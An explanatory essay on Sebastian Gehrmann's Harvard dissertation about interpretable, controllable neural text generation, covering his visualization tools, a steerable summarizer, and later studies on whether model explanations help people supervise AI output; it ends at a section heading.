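# Sebastian Gehrmann's Harvard Dissertation on Human-AI Collaboration in Text Generation

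## The dissertation and its case for keeping writers in control

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer from an input, such as a news article to summarize, a German sentence to translate into English, or a table of facts about a restaurant to describe. By 2019 most researchers approached these tasks with neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples and do not show users why they produced a given text. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Sebastian Gehrmann (2020) argues that this design fails the people who are responsible for the text. He argues that a network that helps with writing should work like a teammate whose reasoning a colleague can follow and correct.

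Gehrmann wrote the dissertation for his doctorate in computer science at Harvard. Barbara Grosz and Alexander Rush advised it, and Stuart Shieber sat on the committee. The title page is dated May 2020, but Gehrmann's CV gives 2019 as the year of the doctorate, and reposted slides date the defence to 18 October 2019. "Current models" in the text therefore means models from 2019 or earlier. Much of the dissertation describes systems that Gehrmann and colleagues built, including two visual tools for inspecting neural networks and a summarizer that a writer can steer. The argument connecting them starts from a change in how computers produce text.

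### From a readable plan to a single network

Older systems generate text in stages, and Gehrmann follows the division that Ehud Reiter set out in 1994. A system first chooses what to communicate and in what order (content determination and text planning), then divides that content among sentences (sentence planning), and finally puts the result into grammatical language (realization). If a hospital system had to summarize a patient's record, the first stage would produce something like a list of facts: the diagnosis, the drug, the date of the next visit. A nurse who wanted to include the patient's allergy could, in principle, add it to the list and let the later stages run as before.

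A sequence-to-sequence model replaces all of this with one network that reads a sequence of words and writes another. Given a source text x, it assigns a probability to an output y by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each word depends on the source and on every word before it in the output. The part of the network that reads the source, the encoder, turns each source word into a vector, a long list of numbers that also reflects the word's surroundings. The decoder, which writes, keeps a vector of its own for the text so far. Attention links the two. At step t the model scores every source word against the decoder's vector and rescales the scores so that they sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the source vectors:

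cₜ = aₜ,₁x₁ + aₜ,₂x₂ + … + aₜ,ₛxₛ

The model uses cₜ and the decoder's vector to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Gehrmann's example is translating the German sentence "Die Farbe des Hundes ist braun". Once the model has produced "The color of the dog is", most of the attention should fall on "braun", and "brown" becomes the likely next word. Always choosing the most likely word can leave the model with no good way to continue, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several of the best partial outputs and extends each of them.

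Developers train such a model "end to end", adjusting all of its parameters together to make the example outputs more probable. This objective rewards the right words but has no term for a plan. The resulting summarizer still favours some parts of an article over others, but that preference is spread across thousands of numbers and appears only as the model produces each word, so a person cannot read it and object before the text is finished. Attention is a partial exception, because its weights attach to words that people can read. But the model computes new weights for every output word, so they show where each word came from and serve poorly as a plan for the whole text.

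Gehrmann points to 2014 work by Green and colleagues on interactive machine translation, which showed promising results with an older, phrase-based system. The same techniques did not carry over to neural networks.

In exchange, researchers got better output, at least by the usual measures. For summaries, that usually means ROUGE, a family of automatic scores that measure the word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one. Gehrmann wants to keep the networks' fluency and restore a step or two that a writer can control, without going back to the old pipeline.

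### Why Anna needs more than a good draft

Gehrmann makes the case through Anna, an imaginary journalist who has finished a long article and needs an abstract. A model could draft one and leave her more time to research other stories.

Neural networks absorb discriminatory biases from their training data and make mistakes that nobody can explain afterwards. These errors can do real harm. Gehrmann cites a faulty translation by Facebook's system that led to a wrongful arrest. Anna is also responsible if she publishes a bad abstract. For this point Gehrmann relies on Dörr and Hollnbuchner's 2017 work on the ethics of automated journalism. They argue that a text generator acts with delegated agency, so the organization that uses it remains responsible for what it does, and each journalist still has a personal duty to be objective, transparent and accurate. They name two common failures, invented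 information and missing information. Missing information is harder for a supervisor to catch because nothing in the text marks the gap.

So Anna must oversee the model, and Gehrmann argues that to do this she must understand how it arrived at its text. This is doubtful in Anna's case, because she wrote the article and can check a few sentences against it without knowing anything about the network. The premise is more plausible where checking the output is slow or impossible, as when a physician receives a prediction based on a long patient record, or someone reads a translation without knowing the original language.

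Gehrmann's next step is the most distinctive one, and it holds up well. Suppose the model does show its reasoning, and Anna sees that it built the abstract around a paragraph she considers minor. She knows what went wrong, but she can still only throw the draft away or rewrite most of it. Explanations alone do not give her back her agency, her power to decide what the text says. For that, she needs to be able to tell the model which content matters and get a new draft that reflects the correction.

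Gehrmann treats interpretability and controllability as necessary for a model that works as a team member. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it reached its output, and controllable if a person can change a step in that reasoning and the output changes to match. He goes much further in the formal thesis statement: "Human-machine collaboration is necessary to effectively generate natural language."

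The key word in that sentence is "effectively". Anna always has the final say over her abstract, even with an opaque model, because she can delete the draft and write her own, but then she loses the time the model was supposed to save. Gehrmann draws on Lai and Tan, who in 2019 described a trade-off in which people gain efficiency from automation by giving up control, with explanations as a way to ease the trade-off. On this view, the case for controllable models assumes that directing a model to the right content takes less effort than repairing its text afterwards. That might well be true, but the answer could differ between a three-sentence abstract and a ten-page report.

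### Older ideas about computers as partners

The idea of the computer as a partner came from Grosz, one of Gehrmann's two advisors, who argued in 1996 that AI should aim to build intelligent partners for solving problems. Gehrmann quotes this argument in the introduction. Grosz also held that developers have to build collaboration into a system from the beginning. In *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems*, written for a course at MIT, Hoffman (2003) judged that Grosz's paper did not clearly support this claim.

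Gehrmann argues that an interface to a neural network can only offer users the choices that the model makes in a readable form. If a summarizer never explicitly computes which source words matter, a designer can't later add a button for changing that selection. The developer has to decide which interactions a writer will want and then build the network to include the corresponding steps. This reverses the usual order, in which designers receive a finished model and build an interface around it.

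Grosz and Shieber had also published a paper with Tamara Babaian in 2002 on a collaborative writing assistant that could recommend citations. Gehrmann distinguishes the dissertation from that project, in which the assistant handled a side task while the writer wrote. Gehrmann wants the person and the model to work on the same sentences, which makes collaboration harder because the model may produce text the writer doesn't want.

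The other main source is the field of interface design. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out twelve principles for software in which the user and an automated service share the work. Gehrmann takes up the ninth, which calls for efficient ways for the two to refine a result together. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting and filled in a calendar entry for the user to correct. It estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help and weighed the expected value of acting,

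p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

against the same sum for doing nothing, where u stands for how good each outcome is for the user. Depending on the result it stayed quiet, asked, or went ahead. When it could not work out a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

Generated text is harder to correct than LookOut's output. LookOut guessed a date, a time and a subject line, and a user can fix a wrong date with a click. A summary about the wrong paragraphs has no such field to change. Horvitz could concentrate on when a program should step in because LookOut's output was already easy to correct, but Gehrmann first has to create a part that users can correct.

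### Three principles, and one that carries the others

In the last chapter, Gehrmann moves from Anna's case to the ethics of text generation in general and proposes three principles. First, a system should be harmless, meaning it cannot generate output that can lead to harm to any person or entity. Second, it should be fair and unbiased in its treatment of individuals, groups and communities. Third, it should have what Gehrmann calls controlled autonomy, which means a person must be able to overwrite, control and dismiss the output if it violates either of the other principles.

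Gehrmann then concedes that all models of the time violated the demands for harmlessness and fairness, and that one could call them unethical even if nobody intended the violation. This unusually frank admission shows how much his argument depends on controlled autonomy, since human control is the safeguard for systems that violate the other principles. The harmlessness principle is probably too strict for any useful system to satisfy, because an accurate translation of a threat can lead to harm.

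The wording of controlled autonomy also fits the rest of the dissertation less well than one would expect. It applies when output is harmful or biased, but Anna complained that the model had picked a dull paragraph. A plain text editor already lets her overwrite and dismiss whatever she likes, so of the three powers, only "control" requires anything new from the model. But human control protects the public only if the human means well, and a propagandist could use it to steer a model sentence by sentence. Gehrmann warns that the abuse of collaborative interfaces becomes more likely as models improve, and asks that research on such dual-use technology come with efforts to prevent misuse.

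### How far the argument reaches

The case for keeping writers in control is strongest when someone will put their name to a text and already has a view of what it should contain, as with journalists or clinicians who write notes. It weakens quickly elsewhere, and Gehrmann identifies some of the exceptions. He notes that a method requiring human oversight and intervention does not suit the processing of massive data, and does not help with tasks that have no shared product, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone.

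That exclusion covers a lot of text generation, including the mistranslation behind the wrongful arrest that Gehrmann uses as a warning. An automatic system on a social network produced the translation, with nobody in Anna's position to steer it. Better tools might help the engineers behind such a system find the fault, and one of Gehrmann's visual tools is designed for that, but a collaborative writing interface would not have helped.

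The two conditions are also less closely linked than the thesis requires. Gehrmann mentions two models from 2019, Grover and CTRL, that let a user influence the style and content of a text through control codes in the input. Users don't have to understand the network's reasoning to use these codes. Later chat assistants take this approach much further by replacing the codes with ordinary sentences. A writer can ask for more about one topic and less about another and get a revised draft. A defender of the dissertation could answer that a request is weaker than a setting, since the model may ignore it and the writer cannot see whether it did. That is a fair reply, but it supports readable internals only as a way to get more reliable control, not as a precondition for any control at all.

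Gehrmann promises to demonstrate that collaborative interfaces for NLG are "necessary, possible, and effective", but some of these claims are much harder to prove than others. One working interface is enough to prove that they are possible. Showing that they are effective would require giving writers the same articles, having some steer the model while others edit its finished drafts, and comparing the time they take, the accuracy of the summaries, and how close each comes to what its writer had in mind. Necessity is harder still to prove, because it means that no other arrangement does as well, and a group of journalists who did fine with ordinary post-editing would be enough to refute it. Anna's story is not evidence for any of these claims, because Gehrmann himself wrote the outcome, in which the corrected summary closely matches the one she had imagined and needs only minor edits.

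## Three studies in making a model's predictions understandable

Before building any tools, Gehrmann groups the people who might want an explanation by what they already know. An architect designs new kinds of neural networks and knows their internals well, but may know little about the subject the network deals with. A trainer adapts an existing design to a new problem. An end user, such as a clinician who receives a risk score, knows the subject but sees only the model's output. An architect might find a plot of a network's internal values useful, but most clinicians couldn't interpret it.

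Gehrmann also separates tools that explain what a model has learned in general from tools that explain one particular decision, and sorts both by how closely the interface connects to the model. In passive observation, the user looks at fixed information, such as a list of influential words. In interactive observation, the user can change the input or pull out internal values and see the results. A third category, interactive collaboration, covers the writing interface later in the dissertation. The three studies move along this scale, from a static list of phrases for clinicians to a debugger in which a trainer overrides the model's choices.

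### Phrases that clinicians recognize

Patient phenotyping means determining from a hospital record whether a patient has a given condition. Medical researchers do this to assemble groups of patients for study, and the evidence often appears only in free text. Gehrmann and colleagues first published their phenotyping study as *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (2017). They used 1,610 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Clinicians and clinical researchers labelled the summaries for ten conditions, including advanced heart disease, alcohol abuse, depression and chronic pain.

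The established method used cTAKES, a program that finds medical terms in a note and maps each one to an entry in a standard dictionary. A simple classifier then predicted the condition from how often each entry occurred. Gehrmann compared this with a convolutional neural network, which turns each word into a vector and slides filters over short phrases. The network keeps each filter's strongest response in the note and combines these responses into a probability. It outperformed the cTAKES method on almost all of the ten conditions, and nobody had to write a list of relevant terms.

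The price was that nobody could read the network's reasons off a list of dictionary entries. Gehrmann's substitute is phrase saliency, which extends a measure that Li and colleagues had defined for single words:

saliency of a phrase = ‖ ∂L / ∂h ‖

Here h is the vector that a filter computes for the phrase, and L is the loss, the penalty for the network's prediction if the patient really had the condition. The derivative measures how the loss changes with a very small change in h, and the norm (the double bars) turns that into a single number. A high score means that the prediction is sensitive to the phrase, but it doesn't show in which direction, because the norm discards the sign. Gehrmann also notes that the scores fade towards zero when a model performs too well, because there is hardly any loss left to change.

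To test the explanations, Gehrmann took the network's five highest-ranked phrases and the cTAKES model's five highest-ranked dictionary entries for each condition, 100 items in all. Clinicians rated them from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator of it). Over 300 ratings, the network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the dictionary entries 1.9. In the lists for alcohol abuse, the cTAKES model ranked "Victim of abuse" first, while the network picked out "EtOH abuse" and "alcohol withdrawal", having learned without help that clinicians write EtOH for alcohol.

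This is decent evidence that the network had learned sensible associations, but weaker evidence that the phrases explain its predictions. The raters did not know which method had produced which item, but they had all helped annotate the notes, so they knew the definitions the network had learned to reproduce. They also saw the top phrases across all the notes, without context, and did not judge predictions about particular patients. The study did not measure whether the phrases helped clinicians catch wrong predictions.

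An accurate and useful explanation can even get a low relevance rating. Gehrmann recounts a well-known model that learned to treat asthma as a good sign in patients with pneumonia, because the hospital sent all patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. An accurate explanation of that model would look wrong to any doctor, which is why the doctor would need to see it. It would probably score badly on a scale that rewards phrases for matching medical knowledge.

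The clinicians' comments were perhaps more useful than their scores. Many wanted to see the phrases highlighted in the full note. When a phrase surprised them, they formed theories about the patient, but they couldn't follow up on these with a fixed list.

### Selecting and matching hidden states

Gehrmann's next tool, introduced in *LSTMVis* (2016), lets architects and trainers, rather than clinicians, follow up on such theories. They can use it to inspect recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a vector of several hundred numbers after each word. Gehrmann calls each number a hidden state. Together, the numbers hold the information the network retains from the text so far, but they are not labeled.

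The user starts with a guess, for instance that the network has learned to recognize noun phrases, and drags the cursor over an example. The user also sets a threshold ℓ, and the tool collects the set S₁ of hidden states that stay at or above ℓ for every word of the selection. To find only the states that respond to this phrase and little else, the user can also require them to be below ℓ just before or after it.

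Next the tool looks through a large collection of text for other stretches that produce a similar pattern. For a stretch from word a to word b, it computes

S₂ = { c : state c is at least ℓ at every word from a to b }

and ranks the stretches by how many states S₁ and S₂ share. Ties go to the stretch with fewer additional active states. The user sees the top 50 matches, and can colour them by known properties such as parts of speech. If the selection was a noun phrase and the matches are nearly all noun phrases, the guess looks good.

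Gehrmann first tried this on an artificial language of parentheses and digits, in which each digit gives the current nesting depth, up to four, as in "( 1 ( 2 2 ) 1 )". After training a network to predict the next symbol, Gehrmann selected "( 4" and found several hidden states that were active there. The matches were other stretches at depth four, some longer than the selection. This is a fair check of the tool because the right answer was known in advance. In a network trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, and a separate statistical analysis confirmed that the hidden states distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases.

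However, a state may be active at depth four even if the network does not use it to predict the next symbol. Testing this would require changing the state and observing the output, which LSTMVis does not support. Gehrmann says that the tool provides clues for further analysis but cannot itself confirm or reject a hypothesis.

Gehrmann and colleagues released LSTMVis publicly in June 2016 and treated the release as a long-term study. The website drew about 5,600 users in its first week, but only about 10% of them tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. The code attracted more committed users, with more than 200 people copying it to make their own modifications. Other researchers applied it to business records and to vague wording in privacy policies. Some specialists therefore found the tool worth using, but visitor counts don't measure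 whether they came to understand their models better.

### Five suspects for one missing word

LSTMVis deals with general patterns and does not explain why a model made a particular mistake. Gehrmann and colleagues built a debugger to do that for sequence-to-sequence models, first described in *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018). Gehrmann demonstrates it through Beth, an imaginary trainer whose German-to-English system has mistranslated "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" (the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets). The model wrote "the longest travel begins when it gets to the streets", omitting "dunkel" (dark).

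The error could have come from any of the model's five stages. Beth begins with the encoder, which turns the German words into vectors. She can't interpret the vector for "dunkel" directly, so the tool searches states from 50,000 training sentences and shows her the sentences with the most similar ones. Most of them contain some form of "dunkel", so the encoder seems to have represented the word correctly. She does the same for the decoder, which writes the English. Its states at "gets" and "streets" resemble states from sentences where the next word was "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so these states were suitable for predicting the right word.

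Attention also looks fine. The tool draws larger weights as thicker lines, and a thick line runs to "dunkel" at the point where "dark" should appear. At the prediction stage, Beth finds that the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". The last stage is meant to correct such mistakes.

That stage is beam search. Ideally the system would score every possible translation and choose the most probable, but a vocabulary of |V| words allows |V|ᵀ sentences of length T, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten-word sentences and a vocabulary of 10,000. Beam search extends only K partial translations at each step. It tries every word in the vocabulary after each one, which gives K × |V| candidates, and keeps the K most probable for the next step. A translation that starts out slightly less probable can still be chosen if its later words fit well, but only if it stays among the top K at each step. The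 tool draws the remaining candidates as a tree, and Beth sees that "dark" was never in it.

She clicks on "dark" in the list of likely next words, which forces the model to use it. The result is "the longest travel begins when it gets dark in the streets". Gehrmann concludes that the search was the most likely cause of the error and that a larger K would probably have kept the right word.

The forced fix is the best evidence in the three studies because Beth changes something and observes the effect. It shows that the model could finish the sentence correctly once it had the right word. It does not fully establish whether the model or the search was at fault, since the model had ranked "to" above "dark" and Gehrmann does not report running the wider search. Beth, like Anna, is also an invented user, so the example shows that the tool can locate this kind of fault, but not how often real trainers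 would find theirs or how long it would take them.

### Can attention explain a prediction?

Beth decided that attention was not at fault because the line to "dunkel" was thick. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that people should not read attention this way. They reasoned that if the weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction.

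They tested both expectations on networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Attention agreed only weakly with gradients (the kind of measure behind Gehrmann's phrase saliency) and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. They then searched for different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved it to "was", the model still classified the review as negative with the same confidence.

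They suspect the encoder causes the trouble. By the time attention weighs the vector for "waste", that vector also carries information from surrounding words, so a weight on the vector is not simply a weight on the word. This applies to Beth's translation model too.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's test was too easy. It changed a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, independently of the parts of the network that compute them, so it did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. Such models existed, but their attention differed less from the original than the earlier experiment had suggested.

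They also tested whether the weights carry useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 (out of 1) with equal weights on all words, 0.905 with the original network's attention, and 0.700 with weights from the deliberately different model. So the original attention did contain information about which words matter.

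The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and accepted that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a decision, but they argue that it can still be an explanation. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model did. The clinicians' ratings measured plausibility, but debugging needs faithfulness, because a trainer who follows a plausible but unfaithful explanation will fix the wrong part.

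*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would prefer attention for measuring word importance when saliency methods exist for that purpose. This favours Gehrmann's phenotyping study over Seq2Seq-Vis, although Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients as the truth either. Attention may also not help people much. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested how attention affects people's trust and reliance, using only tasks where it agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it does not work as an explanation.

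How much this undermines Seq2Seq-Vis is uncertain, because Jain and Wallace explicitly left out translation and similar tasks. Gehrmann offers one small piece of evidence that attention weights can affect the output. A model that rewrites dates had turned "November 09, 1989" into 1998-11-09, with its attention for the last digit of the year split between the 8 and the 9. When the user moved the attention to the 9, the output changed to 1999-11-09, which was still wrong. Beth also has a better reason than the thick line to believe that "dunkel" affected the model's prediction, since "dark" was very nearly its top choice.

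### Do explanations help people judge a model's output?

Gehrmann expects a good explanation to help people build a mental model of the system, so that they can recognize its limits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a direct test of this with GPT-4, a much later kind of model. Twenty-eight people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations of its earlier answers. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

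In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation. The table gives the results. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from their other figures.

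| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support the claim about two-sided arguments better than the claim about the other two. People who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, and had the same overall score as those who saw both sides. But only two-sided arguments made people noticeably better at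 rejecting wrong answers, which is what Anna would need from an explanation. With about 200 judgments per group, even these differences could be partly due to chance.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved their decisions, apparently by making them follow the advice more often. Following advice that is usually right can improve people's scores even if they can't tell when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

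These results are evidence against the hope that showing people a model's reasons is enough to make them good supervisors. They are weaker evidence against Gehrmann's approach, since he found static explanations inadequate in the first study and moved on to interaction. Mishra and colleagues describe more relevant earlier work, in which people saw the intermediate concepts behind a model's prediction. By itself, seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more but didn't make them more accurate. Their agreement tracked the model's performance only when they could also change the concepts.

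### The limits of a finished model

Beth could force a word or redirect attention, but if the encoder had caused the error, she could only have looked at similar sentences, because nobody can usefully edit a vector of several hundred unlabelled numbers by hand. Gehrmann observes that attention was the only internal part of the translation model that people could both understand and manipulate, and concludes that users can interact only with the parts that a model's design exposes. This conclusion shapes the rest of the dissertation. Improving the interface to the same network would help only up to a point, so Gehrmann sets out to change the network.

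## A summarizer that its user can steer

The first network Gehrmann redesigned was a summarizer. People who summarize a text tend to pick out the important phrases first and then reword them. A model that worked in the same two steps would let a writer intervene between them. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush built such a model in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018).

### Blocking words the model should not copy

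They started from the pointer-generator, a summarizer that See and colleagues had presented in 2017. At each step this model can either copy a word from the article or generate one from its vocabulary, and it combines the two options:

p(word) = p(copy) × p(word | copy) + p(generate) × p(word | generate)

The model reuses its attention weights for copying. The probability of copying "ocean" is the total attention on every occurrence of "ocean" in the article.

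Pointer-generators tend to copy passages that are too long. More than half of the words that the baseline model copied were in runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in human-written summaries. Given an article about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday, it copied nearly a whole sentence, including the detail that her husband is a chemistry professor.

The content selector is a second network that reads the article and gives each word i a probability qᵢ of belonging in the summary. Nobody had labelled articles this way, so Gehrmann and colleagues created the labels automatically by comparing each article with its human-written summary. They marked a word as selected if it was part of the longest run of words shared by the two texts, counting only the first appearance of that run. The trained selector found over 60% of the words marked as selected, and more than half of its picks were correct.

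When the system writes a summary, it sets the attention on any word with a score at or below a threshold (between 0.1 and 0.2) to zero, and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Suppose an article had only three words, with these invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Source word | Attention | Selector's score | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husband | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
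| professor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| spotted | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the model puts a probability of 0.8 on copying, the chance of copying "husband" rises from 0.24 to 0.48, and the chance of copying "professor" falls from 0.40 to zero. The model could still generate "professor" from its vocabulary with some of the remaining 0.2. The encoder still reads the whole article, so a masked passage can influence the summary even though the model cannot copy from it.

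### Better scores, mostly from better copying

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the system on CNN-DM, a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with bullet-point summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a generated summary shares with the human-written one, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. The baseline includes a coverage penalty, which discourages the model from returning to the same source words.

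| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.1 | 17.5 | 36.3 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage penalty | 39.12 | 17.35 | 36.12 |
| Correct copying choices supplied in training | 37.70 | 15.63 | 35.49 |
| Selector and summarizer trained together | 37.67 | 15.59 | 35.47 |
| Soft mask applied during training | 38.45 | 16.88 | 35.81 |
| Bottom-up | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |

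By this measure, adding a readable step improved the summaries, so Gehrmann did not have to give up quality to get control. But the step helped only as a separate part added to a finished summarizer. All three attempts to build selection into the training of a single network scored below the baseline.

As the first row shows, simply taking the start of the article also beat the baseline. When Gehrmann and colleagues used the selector to rank whole sentences, only 7.1% of its top three fell outside the first three in the article. It had apparently learned mainly that news stories put the important facts first. That is a sensible default, but Anna would most need to overrule it when her main point comes later. There was plenty of room for correction, since extracting the selector's words directly gave a ROUGE-1 of 42.0, while a perfect selection, chosen with knowledge of the human summary,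 would have scored 67.2.

Most of the gain came from copying fewer wrong words. The share of copied words that also appeared in the human summary rose from 50.0% to 52.8%. The share of words that did not come from the article fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, compared with 14.8% in human summaries. The system therefore hardly paraphrases, which is a weakness in a summarizer but makes the mask a strong control, because if the model can't copy a passage, the passage's content is unlikely to appear in the summary.

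The selector also needs little data. Gehrmann and colleagues applied a summarizer trained on CNN-DM to *New York Times* articles, where it reached a ROUGE-L of 20.55. Adding a selector trained on 1,000 *Times* sentences raised this to 25.32, and 100,000 sentences raised it to 27.69. That is far below the 41.81 of a bottom-up system trained fully on the *Times*, but the improvement suggests that a newsroom could adjust the selection to its own preferences without retraining the summarizer.

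### Hooks and the lever on the track

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (2019). In collaborative semantic inference (CSI), developers choose a decision that users would understand and make it an explicit variable z inside the model. They call this variable a hook. For a summarizer, z could stand for which parts of the article matter:

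p(next word | text so far, x) = Σ_z p(next word | text so far, x, z) × p(z | text so far, x)

Here x is the article. A prediction network, which chooses words given a value of z, provides the first factor. A hook network provides the second by estimating how likely that value is. The sum runs over all possible values of z.

Gehrmann compares the hook to a lever that sends a train down the left or right track. A model without a lever may correctly predict where the train will end up, but an observer can't tell which track it will take. If the lever is visible, the observer can tell the route in advance (forward inference) or work out afterwards which track the train took (backward inference), and can also move the lever.

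Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hook network gives a probability of 0.8 that a paragraph about an ancient ocean matters to the summary. The next word is "ocean" with probability 0.5 if the paragraph matters and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the overall probability of "ocean" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If a writer rules the paragraph out, the 0.8 becomes zero and the probability of "ocean" drops to 0.1. Backward inference uses the same numbers. If the model wrote "ocean", the probability that it had treated the paragraph as important is 0.40 / 0.42, or about 0.95.

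In the prototype, every word of the article has its own hook. When a user deselects a sentence, the system sets the prior probability of each of its words to zero. The selector then cannot mark those words as important, and the mask stops the model from copying them. Gehrmann used only this kind of hook because more kinds make training harder and might overwhelm users.

### Anna summarizes an article about Mars

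Gehrmann demonstrates the interface with a story in which Anna summarizes a CNN article about water on Mars. The article is on the left and the summary on the right. Blue highlights show what the model may use, red underlines show what the summary already covers, and grey ribbons connect each summary sentence to its sources.

Anna selects the whole article and asks for three sentences. The ribbons show that the model has split one long sentence from the article into two. She likes the focus but wants more detail, so she restricts the selection to the passages already covered and asks for another sentence. The new sentence is about Mars losing its water over billions of years. She deletes it, deselects the source sentence that influenced it most, and tries again. The next one is about water in the polar ice caps, and she keeps it.

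Next Anna types "the water is", and the model adds that it is "very likely wet for a longer period of time" than scientists had thought. She changes "is" to "was". She then selects a sentence about the ocean's depth that the summary has not used, and the model returns it almost word for word but replaces the named source, Villanueva, with "nasa scientists say". She removes a repeated "scientists say", checks the red underlines and is satisfied with her six sentences.

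The session shows quick and specific control over content, but also a limit that Gehrmann does not discuss. Anna approved a sentence saying that water was wet, where the subject should presumably have been Mars. The underlines and ribbons show her which part of the article a sentence relates to, but not whether the sentence is true or makes sense, which is a serious gap for a journalist responsible for accuracy.

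### Where the prototype departs from the framework

The framework derives forward and backward inference from one set of probabilities, but the prototype uses separately trained networks. The selector is trained on its own, as in 2018, and its scores determine which words the model may copy. For backward inference, Gehrmann trained another network, which compares the article's words with the summary's and estimates which article words the summary covers.

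The red underlines are therefore one network's estimate of what a text covers, not a record of how another network produced it. Gehrmann and colleagues replaced an early version that was accurate but of little use in the interface with one that matched human intuition. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms for attention, this makes the display plausible but does not show that it is faithful. Separating the networks is still useful because the backward network can also analyze sentences that Anna wrote herself.

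The summarizer's attention ribbons are more reliable than the attention lines in Seq2Seq-Vis, where a thick line only suggested that a word had influenced the translation. The summarizer's attention directly sets the probability of copying each word, so a heavy weight has a definite meaning whenever the model copies.

Gehrmann shows that such a system can be built, but not that it helps writers, because he reports no controlled comparison of writers using the interface. He mentions pilot studies in which users found one combined view of the highlights more useful than separate views. The 2019 journal paper reports the same finding but attributes it to "internal tests", and neither version gives the number of participants. The journal paper includes no other user study, and Gehrmann and his colleagues leave systematic evaluation to future work.

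### From steering one text to steering thousands

Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush, who had both worked on CSI, later extended it to text generated from tables. *GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) attaches a control state to every output word, chosen from a small set of labels that the interface shows as colours. During training, the states come to represent different kinds of content, such as a restaurant's name or location.

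Their example is Alice, an imaginary developer whose chatbot describes restaurants. She wants it to mention only the cuisine and the type of establishment, but the model also adds the location. She types the sentence she would have liked, "the phoenix is a french pub", and the system infers the sequence of states behind it. She applies this sequence to other restaurants, but it fails for Strada, which has a one-word name and no listed cuisine. The model repeats the name and invents a type of food. Alice edits the sequence so that the name can have any length and the cuisine is optional, which solves both problems.

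GenNI fixes two weaknesses of the summarizer. Strobelt and colleagues train the backward-inference network together with the generator, which is much closer to the original formula but still only approximates the exact answer. Alice's rule also applies to any number of future texts, so nobody has to steer each one.

The drawback is that the hook is harder to understand. Alice has to work out from examples that blue stands for the restaurant's name, whereas Anna knows immediately what deselecting a sentence does. The evidence is also no stronger than before, because a model architect carried out the reported use cases and there was no controlled user study.

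### What a hook offers that a prompt does not

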